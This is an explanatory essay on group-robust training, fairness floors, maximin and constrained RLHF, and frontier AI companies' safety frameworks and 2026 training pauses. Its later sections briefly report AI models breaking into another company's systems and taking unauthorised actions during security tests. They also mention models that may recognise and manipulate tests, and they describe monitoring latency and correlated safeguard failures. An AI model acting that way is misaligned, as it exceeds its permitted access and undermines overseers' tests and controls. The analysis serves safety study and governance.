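minimise over θ: the maximum over g of E[ loss(θ) | group g ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and g for a group. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Give every group the same weight, with the weights adding up to 1.
2. Take a training example and calculate the model's loss on it.
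3. Multiply the weight of that example's group by e^(η × loss), where η is a small step size, and rescale the weights so that they again add up to 1.
4. Adjust the model to reduce its loss on the example, by an amount proportional to the group's weight.
5. Repeat with another example.

If two groups have losses of 0.2 and 1.0, one round with an unrealistically large η of 1 changes their weights from 0.5 each to 0.31 and 0.69. Training then concentrates on the second group until its loss falls. The method takes less than 5 per cent longer than ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues proved that it converges for convex losses, where any local minimum is also a global minimum. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so the evidence that the method works for them is experimental.

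### Why the first attempt failed

At first, group DRO achieved little because a large neural network can fit its training data perfectly. Its loss on every training group then falls almost to zero, and no worst group is left to favour. Ordinary models classified at least 99.9 per cent of every training group correctly, but on new data their worst-group accuracy was only 60.0 per cent for Waterbirds, 41.1 for CelebA and 65.7 for MultiNLI. Group DRO raised the Waterbirds figure to 76.9 per cent and left the other two almost unchanged.

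Sagawa and colleagues then added regularisation, which stops a model from fitting its training data perfectly. They either penalised large parameters much more heavily than usual or stopped training early. With the heavier penalty, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.6 per cent on Waterbirds and 86.7 on CelebA. Under ordinary training, the same kind of penalty lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0 to 21.3 per cent, while average accuracy stayed near 96. A regularised model can't fit every training example, so the training objective determines which ones it gets wrong.

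Small groups also lose more accuracy on new data. In one regularised Waterbirds model, accuracy fell by 15.4 percentage points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding C/√n to each group's training loss, where n is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant they tuned. The next table gives test accuracy after they tuned every method. "Equal sampling" means ordinary training that draws from each group equally often.

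| Dataset | Smallest group in training | Average: ordinary | Average: group DRO | Worst group: ordinary | Worst group: equal sampling | Worst group: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 of 4,795 | 97.0% | 93.5% | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 1,387 of 162,770 | 94.9% | 92.9% | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 1,521 of 206,175 | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

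Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points and raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points. Most people would accept that trade-off in a medical test, for example. On the two image datasets, however, equal sampling achieved most of the gain. It failed on MultiNLI, where it overemphasised the rare group at the expense of others. Group DRO avoids this because it weights each group by how badly the model performs on it rather than by the group's size.

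### Cheaper methods and unknown groups

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, which is often expensive or impossible to get. Last-layer retraining needs far fewer labels. The developer trains a network normally, discards its final layer and fits a new one on a smaller set of held-out examples. This can work because a normally trained network has often learned to detect both the bird and the background, and only its last layer relies too heavily on the background.

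Researchers had reported that last-layer retraining helped small groups even when the held-out examples were as unbalanced as the training data, and called this a "free lunch". Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested the claim in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* by varying the small groups from 5 to 100 per cent of the size of the large ones. Retraining brought significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. Their experiments did not support the explanation they had expected, which was that the gains came from the way networks represent their training data.

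Two other methods use no group labels. One balances the classes, such as waterbirds and landbirds, and the other gives more weight to examples that the first model got wrong. Both worked mainly by balancing the groups indirectly. This is fairly encouraging for developers because a modest number of well-chosen examples can replace an elaborate training method, but someone still has to know which examples are scarce. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy declined as the groups approached equal size, so equal numbers are not always best.

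A developer who does not know the groups can train on whichever examples have the highest losses. *RobustDebias* (2026) describes one such method, TopK DRO, as well as a method that infers hidden groups from a language model's internal representations. Averaging only the highest losses amounts to using conditional value at risk, with examples in place of scenarios. An obvious weakness is that mislabelled examples also have high losses. Hill and colleagues note that even Waterbirds contains some incorrect labels.

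The survey *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that human-defined categories may not match the distinctions that matter for the model. For instance, a hospital might check its diagnostic model by age and sex when the model actually does poorly on images from one old scanner.

Developers of large language models have applied the idea to sources of text, such as code, books and web pages. DoReMi chooses the mixture of sources by minimising the largest excess loss, which is the model's loss on a source minus a reference model's loss on the same source. This is close to minimax regret. The method uses excess loss because some text is hard for any model to predict, and minimising the largest raw loss would waste effort on that text.

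A large model is usually trained on each piece of text only once, which makes the loss signals noisy. According to *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026), the weights can therefore swing back and forth and may need a large part of the training text to settle. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) reports a preliminary test of a steadier update on a 1.3-billion-parameter language model. The test measured average accuracy across tasks, so it does not show that the worst-served source or group gained.

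### Equality that helps nobody

Developers often measure fairness by the gap in accuracy between groups. C is the best of the three models in the first table by that measure, because its gap is zero. But B is more accurate than C for both groups, so replacing B with C to close B's six-point gap would leave both groups worse off.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call this levelling down in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. The term also covers cases where the better-served group loses and nobody gains. The usual fairness measures compare groups on accuracy, the share of true cases found or the rate of positive decisions, and lowering the higher figure closes a gap in any of these just as well as raising the lower one. In cancer screening, a developer could satisfy such a measure by missing more cancers in one group until the model missed as many as in another.

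They object to levelling down, in which the better-served group loses and the people the loss is supposed to help gain nothing. They do not object to every loss for the better-served group. In moving from A to B, group 1 loses four points and group 2 gains twenty-eight, and if no available model achieves that gain without the loss, the loss has a purpose. The same applies when a health service can screen only a fixed number of people and must invite fewer from one group to invite more from another.

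Some egalitarians would reply that equality is valuable in itself, or that a shared burden might push a society to fix the underlying problem. Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that such justifications rarely apply to machine learning as developers practise it. They add that levelling down can stigmatise the disadvantaged group and weaken solidarity with it. People who now get worse diagnoses so that a metric is equal across groups have some reason for resentment.

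Their alternative is a minimum rate constraint, a floor constraint that requires a model to reach a set level of performance for each group but not to perform equally above it. With a minimum of 85 per cent, B and C both pass, and B has the higher average accuracy.

A minimum rate also avoids an extreme result of maximin. If a model D scored 88.1 per cent on both groups, group DRO would select it over B, although per 10,000 cases D would make about 560 more errors in group 1 and only half an error fewer in group 2. A minimum of 85 per cent would still select B. The choice of minimum matters, since 60 per cent would admit A and 90 per cent would exclude all four models.

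### Raters who want different answers

People disagree about what makes a good answer from a chatbot, whereas a picture of a bird has a correct label. Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the language model to give answers with a high predicted reward. With a single reward model, each group's influence depends on its share of the data. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) points out that this disadvantages a minority even when its members all agree.

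Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, measured how group size affects a reward model's accuracy, using two groups of simulated raters with different tastes. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted 66.8 per cent of the first group's choices and 70.4 per cent of the second's. When the first group was ten times as large, the figures were 71.6 per cent and 42.0 per cent, the second of which is below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

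One remedy is to fit a separate reward model for each group and apply maximin. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusts the language model to raise that reward. *MPO* (2025) shows that this is equivalent to maximizing a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, with the weights chosen to make the sum as low as possible, much as in group DRO.

If nobody knows which rater belongs to which group, the algorithm first assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices. It then refits the reward models and repeats the assignment. In the simulation, it sorted every rater correctly after four rounds, although the researchers had fixed the number of groups at two.

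For one pair of groups, the maximin model beat the original language model in 57.5 per cent of comparisons judged by the first group's preferences and 60.0 per cent judged by the second's. A model trained with a single reward model, on raters split ten to one, won 55.1 and 45.1 per cent. But the maximin model learned from evenly split raters, so it is fairer to compare it with a single-reward-model version trained on an even split, which won 56.0 and 52.0 per cent. The maximin model's eight-point advantage for the second group is based on only 50 test prompts. GPT-4 acted as both the raters and the judge.

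Maximin works less well when the worst-served group is small. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated an earlier experiment in which the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones. The minority's results came close to parity only when its share reached about 20 per cent. With fewer raters, the minority's reward model was too inaccurate, so training optimised for a poor estimate of its preferences. Mukherjee and colleagues instead use everyone's data to learn the traits that groups share, and each group's own data only to learn the differences. This raised win rates by up to 20 per cent over the original method.

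The least satisfied group is also hard to identify, because a comparison shows which answer someone prefers, not how satisfied they are with either. Adding 10 points to every score in one group's reward model would make that group look better served without changing the model's predictions of which answers the group prefers. The result of maximin therefore depends partly on how the developer sets each group's scale.

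*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) compares each group's welfare with the best it could have had from any fixed choice of answers. It defines distortion as the ratio of that best welfare to the actual welfare, so a distortion of 1.25 means that the best fixed choice would have given the group 25 per cent more welfare. The paper's method limits distortion for every group on a list at once, even if the groups overlap. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, average worst-group distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that ignored groups.

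The method works by giving different people different answers. If half the users want only answer X and half want only answer Y, any single policy satisfies half of them on average, but a system that knows which group each user belongs to can satisfy everyone. Some conflicts between groups therefore come from the assumption that everyone must get the same answer. Giving different answers does not resolve conflicts over shared risks, such as the risk from helping someone make a weapon.

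The guarantee also weakens for small groups. The number of comparisons needed for a given statistical error grows only slowly with the number of groups but is inversely proportional to the share of the smallest one, so a group with 1 per cent of users needs ten times as much data in total as one with 10 per cent. Even with unlimited data, the limit on distortion is

(β / 2) × (e^β + 1) / (e^β − 1)

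where β measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. The limit is about 1.3 at β = 2 and 2.5 at β = 5. It rises because someone who always picks the better answer gives no clue whether it is slightly better or much better.

Collecting more data from the right people also helps. Developers increasingly use AI to imitate human raters, but it imitates some people less accurately than others. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) directed human labelling towards a chosen group and poorly represented people. Using human labels for 20 per cent of the comparisons closed 75 to 86 per cent of the gap in predictive performance between training only on AI labels and training only on human labels.

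### A cap on harmful answers

Maximin over raters treats safety as one more preference. Constrained training makes it a requirement instead. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, had raters judge helpfulness and harm separately, and trained a reward model on the first and a cost model on the second. The language model then had to solve

maximise E[reward] subject to E[cost] ≤ d

where d is the cap. To enforce it, the algorithm maximises

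E[reward] − λ × (E[cost] − d)

and keeps changing λ, known as a Lagrange multiplier. While the average cost is above the cap, λ rises and harmful answers become more expensive. Once the cost falls below the cap, λ falls too and training can concentrate on helpfulness. If the cap is a harm rate of 10 per cent, the measured rate is 30 per cent and λ moves by half the difference, it rises by 0.1 at each step. At a measured rate of 6 per cent, it falls by 0.02.

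After three rounds, the share of harmful answers on a test set fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent, and human judges found the model more helpful. Dai and colleagues compared the method's adjustable multiplier with seven fixed penalties. High and low penalties reduced either helpfulness or safety, and even moderate ones performed worse than the multiplier.

The constraint originally required every answer to be harmless, but that was too hard to enforce, so it was relaxed to an average. Safe answers have negative costs in this system, so they can offset harmful ones. For example, nine answers with a cost of −2 and one very harmful answer with a cost of 15 average −0.3, which meets a cap of zero.

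Measuring an average over a limited number of answers also leaves room for luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added a final test on data that the developer keeps out of training. The model passes only if

average cost + t × s / √m ≤ cap

where s is the standard deviation of the costs, m the number of test answers and t a factor set by the desired confidence. For example, take a cap of zero, an average cost of −0.5, a standard deviation of 8 and 90 per cent confidence. With 1,000 test answers the upper bound is about −0.18 and the model passes. With 100 it is about 0.53, and the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". Lack of evidence thus counts against release.

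In 30 trials at 90 per cent confidence, the algorithm never returned a model that exceeded the cap. This puts the true failure rate below about 10 per cent, just enough to support the 90 per cent guarantee. In single runs at five different caps, the new method met all five, while the original exceeded the two strictest. GPT-4 also rated the new method's answers better for both helpfulness and harmlessness, so the stricter constraint did not make the model less useful in these tests.

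### When the harm meter is wrong

A cap works only if the quantity it limits is measured accurately. Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, trained a model that answers questions about images, with caps of 10 per cent on harmful help and 10 per cent on refusals of harmless requests. A second AI model, which scored the answers, put the refusal rate at 18 per cent when it was actually 2 per cent, so the cap on refusals always appeared to be exceeded. The multiplier for that cap kept rising and pushed the first model to refuse less, which largely cancelled the pressure to refuse harmful requests.

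In general, if a scorer overstates a rate by b percentage points, training that settles will hold the true rate at the cap minus b. Here the cap was 10 per cent and the overstatement was 16 points, which would require an impossible true rate of minus 6 per cent. A scorer that understated harm by 10 points would allow a true rate of 20 per cent under the same cap, making the limit ineffective without anyone changing it, as with the 737 MAX.

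Han also found that a common training algorithm, GRPO, can cancel the multiplier. GRPO compares several answers to one prompt and rescales the differences between their scores to a standard size. On a harmful prompt, a higher λ enlarges all these differences by the same factor, and the rescaling removes that factor.

Correcting the scores took about 200 labelled answers for each question the scorer had to judge. With that correction and a version of GRPO that preserves the multiplier, 4.8 per cent of the model's answers to 1,037 adversarial prompts were harmful, compared with 7.6 per cent with the biased scores and 8.9 per cent with ordinary GRPO and no cap. The model still refused only a few per cent of harmless requests.

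Other recent work tries to replace the average with something stricter. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) sets a constraint for each training example. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes RAD, a method that constrains the whole distribution of harm scores. The paper's own method leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model generates an answer. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) extends the constraints, with high probability, to every version of the model that runs during training, which matters if the model is already talking to people while it learns.

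### Unnamed groups and deliberate attacks

Methods that start from a fixed list of groups protect only those groups, and only on average. Model B could score 88 per cent for group 2 even if it were right less than half the time for a fifth of that group. Listing more groups helps up to a point, but ten overlapping characteristics produce up to 1,024 combinations, many with too few people to measure.

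The statistical guarantees also assume that future data resemble the training or test data. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that theirs can weaken if harmful requests become more common or users rephrase them to avoid detection. In Han's experiments, the corrected model gave harmful help on 12.8 per cent of prompts from a collection of attacks absent from its training data. That was less than half the rate without a cap, but above the 10 per cent cap.

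A deliberate attacker is a harder problem than an unfamiliar user. A model that gives dangerous help on one prompt in 10,000 meets a 1 per cent cap on the average rate of harm, but an attacker who finds that prompt can use it repeatedly and share it with others. A low average rate therefore gives little protection against catastrophic misuse, and developers need to test their safeguards against people who are trying to defeat them.

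## AI companies' safety frameworks: voluntary minimums and competition

The companies that develop frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, have mostly written their own safety rules for them. A safety framework is a company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards it then requires. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

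Anthropic's framework originally came close to a floor constraint, because the company promised to stop if it could not make a more capable model safe enough. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, arguing that a company that stops alone might leave the world less safe. Six months later, OpenAI paused some of its training, partly because a new model might have crossed a threshold in OpenAI's own framework.

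### Thresholds, tests and safeguards

A framework consists of if-then rules. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that tests AI models, describes the usual design. The company names a level of capability that would make a model dangerous, and tests for it during training, before release and afterwards. If a model reaches that level, the company must have stronger safeguards in place. If those safeguards can't manage the risk, it must halt development or release.

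In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), for example, a model reaches the lowest threshold if it could significantly help someone with a basic science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic protects such models with measures against theft and with classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers. OpenAI has two capability levels for each type of danger. The Decoder explains that a model with High capability needs safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability needs them during development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

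Such a rule is a floor, because a large expected profit does not excuse the company from it. But whereas the Dutch flood standard caps the probability that a person dies, a framework's rule is triggered by what a model can do. Suppose that 1,000 people a year try to use a model to make a weapon, that 1 in 100 gets past the safeguards, and that 1 in 1,000 of those causes a catastrophe. The yearly risk is about 1 per cent. If the model becomes popular and ten times as many people try, the risk rises to almost 10 per cent, but no new threshold applies because the model is no more capable than before.

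Companies have a good reason to judge models by their capabilities. They can test how accurately a model answers questions about viruses, but they have no data on how many people would misuse it or how often they would succeed. The FAA similarly grades failures by severity, but it also sets a numerical limit on the probability of failures in each grade.

This kind of rule also covers only the capabilities it lists. Anthropic has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for models in sensitive positions that could commit sabotage, and one for models that could automate research. Hacking has no threshold of its own, although hacking by AI models led both Anthropic and OpenAI to pause training in the summer of 2026.

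Each company sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides what the results mean. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes recommendations and management decides. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained in place (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

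### What Anthropic promised in 2023 and what it promises now

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defined capability levels and the safeguards for each. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels".

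The details had already changed several times. The next table lists some of the changes from 2024 and 2025, with the reasons Anthropic recorded for them.

| Date | Before | After | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Tests specified in advance | A case that the model is far enough from each threshold | Fixed tests may miss new risks or be too cautious |
| October 2024 | Full assessment after three months of improvements | After six months | Frequent tests crowded out thorough ones |
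| October 2024 | Ability to survive and copy itself triggers stricter safeguards | It triggers more tests and faster preparation | At the level first considered, the ability does not need the stricter safeguards |
| March 2025 | Tests for the next level ready when a model reaches the current one | All thresholds reconsidered at each upgrade of safeguards | Capabilities do not fall into neat levels |
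| May 2025 | Protection against theft by most insiders | No protection required against sophisticated or state-compromised insiders | The main threats do not depend on theft by staff |

Each reason is plausible, and Anthropic also added thresholds in these years, including one for models that speed up AI research. But it dropped many of the first version's specific requirements, such as a sixfold buffer between current models and the danger level. It is much harder for an outsider to check whether a company made a good case than whether it ran a named test on time. The last change also made the security standard easier to meet in the same month that Anthropic first applied it to a model.

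The February 2026 rewrite went further by separating the measures Anthropic will take whatever others do from those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic recommends that, at each threshold, developers make a strong argument that their models will not lead to catastrophe. It says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets instead of hard commitments.

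Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. Test results had been ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Governments had also acted more slowly than it had hoped. Finally, some of the safeguards for future models might be impossible for one company to implement alone. For example, RAND's strictest security standard, meant to protect against the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible".

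That last point is a weak reason for giving up a promise to pause. In the town example, a floor of 1 per 100,000 ruled out every design, and the correct response was to build nothing. A pause was meant for cases where a company cannot build the required safeguards. Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, and it deserves some credit for refusing to. But being unable to build the safeguards justifies continuing only if someone less careful would otherwise build the same thing, so the case for the rewrite depends mostly on what rivals do.

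Anthropic retains some commitments to delay in three scenarios involving its competitors. These commitments apply mainly to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and clearly no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument for safety or believes it has lost its lead.
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety, Anthropic will match them and delay if necessary.
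- If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these covers the case that motivated the rewrite, a careless competitor close behind. Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances. A single secretive competitor is also enough to release Anthropic from the second promise.

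Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if the usual yearly improvement is equivalent to having 9 times as much computing power, the doubled rate is equivalent to having 81 times as much. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that steady progress would not count, even if it would have been dramatically slower without AI. It has revised this definition twice since February.

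The new policy makes a weaker promise but requires more disclosure. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models and explain whether the benefits justify them. It must acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds relatively little to the risk from rivals' models. If a comparison with rivals is a major reason for going ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. A third party will check about once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its judgments were right.

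In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi wrote that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments", but thought doing so openly was more honest than quietly breaking them later. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, including if other developers did not follow similar rules. Still, many readers had reasonably taken its promise to pause as unconditional.

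### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI rewrote its safety framework in April 2025. *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) concentrates on three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Under a new clause, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

OpenAI attached four conditions. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than its competitors'. These conditions are stricter than a right to copy the competition. The public announcement is particularly useful because outsiders could object.

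The condition about overall risk, however, becomes easier to meet as the rival becomes more dangerous. If anyone can already get help with a weapon from a rival's unprotected model, a second unprotected model adds little risk. If the rival has no safeguards, almost any safeguard is more protective. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and of a change that made testing for political disinformation voluntary.

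### Google DeepMind's four versions

Google DeepMind's framework uses "critical capability levels" as thresholds. The first version covered autonomy, biology, cybersecurity and AI research, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, a summary in the AGORA database of AI policies. In February 2025 the company added measures against deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims.

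The third version, in September 2025, defined the levels more precisely to identify the threats that needed the strictest governance, and described how the company would decide whether a risk was acceptable (Google DeepMind, 2025). *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (Google DeepMind, 2026) added a set of "tracked" levels in some areas. An outside assessment, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the tracked levels and a higher security standard, but found the new section on governance thin and the framework still dependent on internal judgment.

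According to ConductAtlas, which tracks company policies, an internal body at Google DeepMind must approve a documented argument that a model is safe before the company can release it broadly. Google DeepMind also acknowledges that its security measures provide their full benefit only if the rest of the industry adopts them. Protecting one company's model from theft, for example, achieves little if a thief can steal an equally capable one elsewhere.

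### The review of July 2026

The most detailed recent criticism comes from the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns for strong measures against catastrophic AI risk. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used public documents and a survey of the companies, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades.

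The review found that four companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or voided pledges to pause if their models approached specified danger levels. The reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Only five of the nine companies had published a framework at all.

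| Company | Published framework | Grade for frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B− |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C |
| Meta | Yes | C− |
| xAI | Yes | D |
| Z.ai | No | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D− |
| DeepSeek | No | F |
| Mistral | No | F |

The reviewers were angry about Anthropic's revision of its framework but still gave the framework the highest grade because it was the most detailed. They also found that companies rarely gave numbers for their thresholds, so the public could not tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership could override its safety advisers, and it was unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. None of the companies had run trials to measure how much its flagship model helped people with dangerous tasks.

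The finding about pledges is more reliable than the grades, because anyone can compare two versions of a policy. The grades depend on a panel that includes several prominent advocates who share the institute's concerns (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). They are also not very precise, since OpenAI's overall score of 2.28 appears as a C in the institute's table and a C+ in its text.

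Axios printed only one company's reply to the review, from Mistral, which was not among the five companies that answered the survey. Mistral publishes its models for others to modify and said the review penalised that approach. It argued that its customers can add the controls they need, and that letting a few companies decide behind closed doors what is safe is itself a risk. The point about concentrated power is fair, but the argument does not answer the concern about deliberate misuse, because customers who can add safeguards can also remove them. Anthropic's best answer to the main finding was the argument about rivals already in its policy.

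### When a threshold held up training

The review came just before the clearest case of a framework delaying work. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. Its earlier models had reached only the High level. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) also reported the pause. In September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model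 to meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI has since released Astra, so the threshold delayed the release but did not prevent it.

OpenAI cited another cause besides the framework, an incident in which its models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. Astra was not involved, but the incident might well have forced a pause even without a framework. The written threshold clearly made a doubtful test result count against the model, since OpenAI acted when it could no longer rule out the danger and did not wait until it was sure.

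OpenAI now monitors its strongest models during training and testing with tools, looking for signs of unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards. It estimates that this takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the models themselves. The system should send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. Staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm; otherwise, they are expected to pause the activity. A model could therefore continue for about an hour after detection, and a capable hacker can do a lot in that time.

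Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI did not monitor all training and use of models with tools, but concentrated on the work it considered riskiest. Its safety framework dated mostly from 2023, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes, and OpenAI began to rewrite it after the incident.

Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). In one of them, its model Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government security test. Anthropic paused even though it had given up its promise to pause alone months earlier. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed both companies' pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

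Adler is right that the two pauses are limited evidence. They show that a company can slow down during fierce competition, but both followed embarrassing incidents and lasted weeks, and each company decided for itself when to resume. A year-long pause with a rival about to overtake would be a much harder test.

### If the careful companies stop alone

Anthropic argues that the risk to society depends on the actions of all AI developers. If one paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

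A pause by one company reduces total risk only if its rivals add less risk in response than the pause removes. Suppose a careful company adds 1 percentage point to the yearly risk of catastrophe and its rivals add 6, for a total of 7. If the careful company stops, the pause makes matters worse if its rivals become more reckless and their risk rises to 8, but helps if their risk rises only to 6.5. Nobody knows the real figures, and the company estimating them would lose money by stopping.

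Every company can also make this argument at the same time. If ten companies each add 1 percentage point of risk, each can truthfully say that nine-tenths of the risk would remain without it. All ten continue, and together they produce a risk that none of them would defend. Anthropic's requirement to disclose absolute risk, not just the company's own small addition, partly addresses this problem.

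Critics argue that a safety standard is not a minimum if a company can lower it in response to what its rivals do. Boeing could not have asked the FAA for a weaker standard on the grounds that Airbus had built a less safe aircraft, and the Dutch limit on individual risk doesn't loosen when a neighbouring polder has bad dikes. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* cites a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard their safety policies once they became inconvenient. They reasoned that investors who pay for billion-dollar training runs will not tolerate promises that reduce their returns.

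The critics are right that a rule with an exception for competition guarantees nothing to someone who would die in a catastrophe, and competition is when they most need a guarantee. But an unconditional promise also provides little protection if the company would break it as soon as a rival drew level, and it misleads anyone who relies on it. Both sides can therefore accept that the minimum has to bind rivals too. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI now argues for common rules of this kind, having described its own pause as costly.

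### What a safety case would have to show

Even a perfect score on safety tests does not show that a determined attacker will fail. Suppose testers make 10,000 attempts to get dangerous help from a model and none succeeds. By the same calculation as for driverless cars, the true success rate of such attempts could still be 3 in 10,000. A model with that rate would score 99.97 per cent on average, but an attacker who made 5,000 independent attempts would have a 78 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

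To keep that attacker's chance below 1 in 1,000, the failure rate would have to be about 1 in 5 million. Showing this by testing alone would take about 15 million attempts without a failure. Even that estimate would be too optimistic, since real attackers learn from each attempt and try things the testers never thought of.

Tests for dangerous capabilities can underestimate a model. It may fail at a task only because the testers did not find the right way to ask or gave it poor tools. Anthropic also warns that models may increasingly be able to recognise and manipulate tests. Some failures appear only in real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks after it failed in ways that existing tests did not capture. OpenAI built new tests from those failures before restoring limited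 access.

Other safety-critical industries deal with rare disasters by requiring a safety case, the kind of structured argument that driverless cars need under the United Nations rule. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) discusses the use of safety cases for frontier AI. A safety case may include test scores, but it must also explain why they are enough evidence of safety.

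For a frontier model, the argument might start from the claim that no small team could use the model to cause a catastrophe. The developer could support this by showing that the model lacks the necessary ability. If the model has the ability, the developer must show that its safeguards would stop a determined team and that nobody could steal the model and remove the safeguards. Anthropic's recommendations for the most capable models also cover threats from people inside the company, including the chief executive, and harm that the model might cause on its own initiative.

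The difficult part is showing that the barriers do not fail together. Suppose a dangerous request has to pass three barriers, each of which fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail 1 time in a million. But if a single disguise gets past all three 1 time in 1,000, the risk is about a thousand times higher. This is a real possibility when the barriers are AI models with similar training. A convincing safety case would therefore need evidence from people who had tried to get past all the barriers at once.

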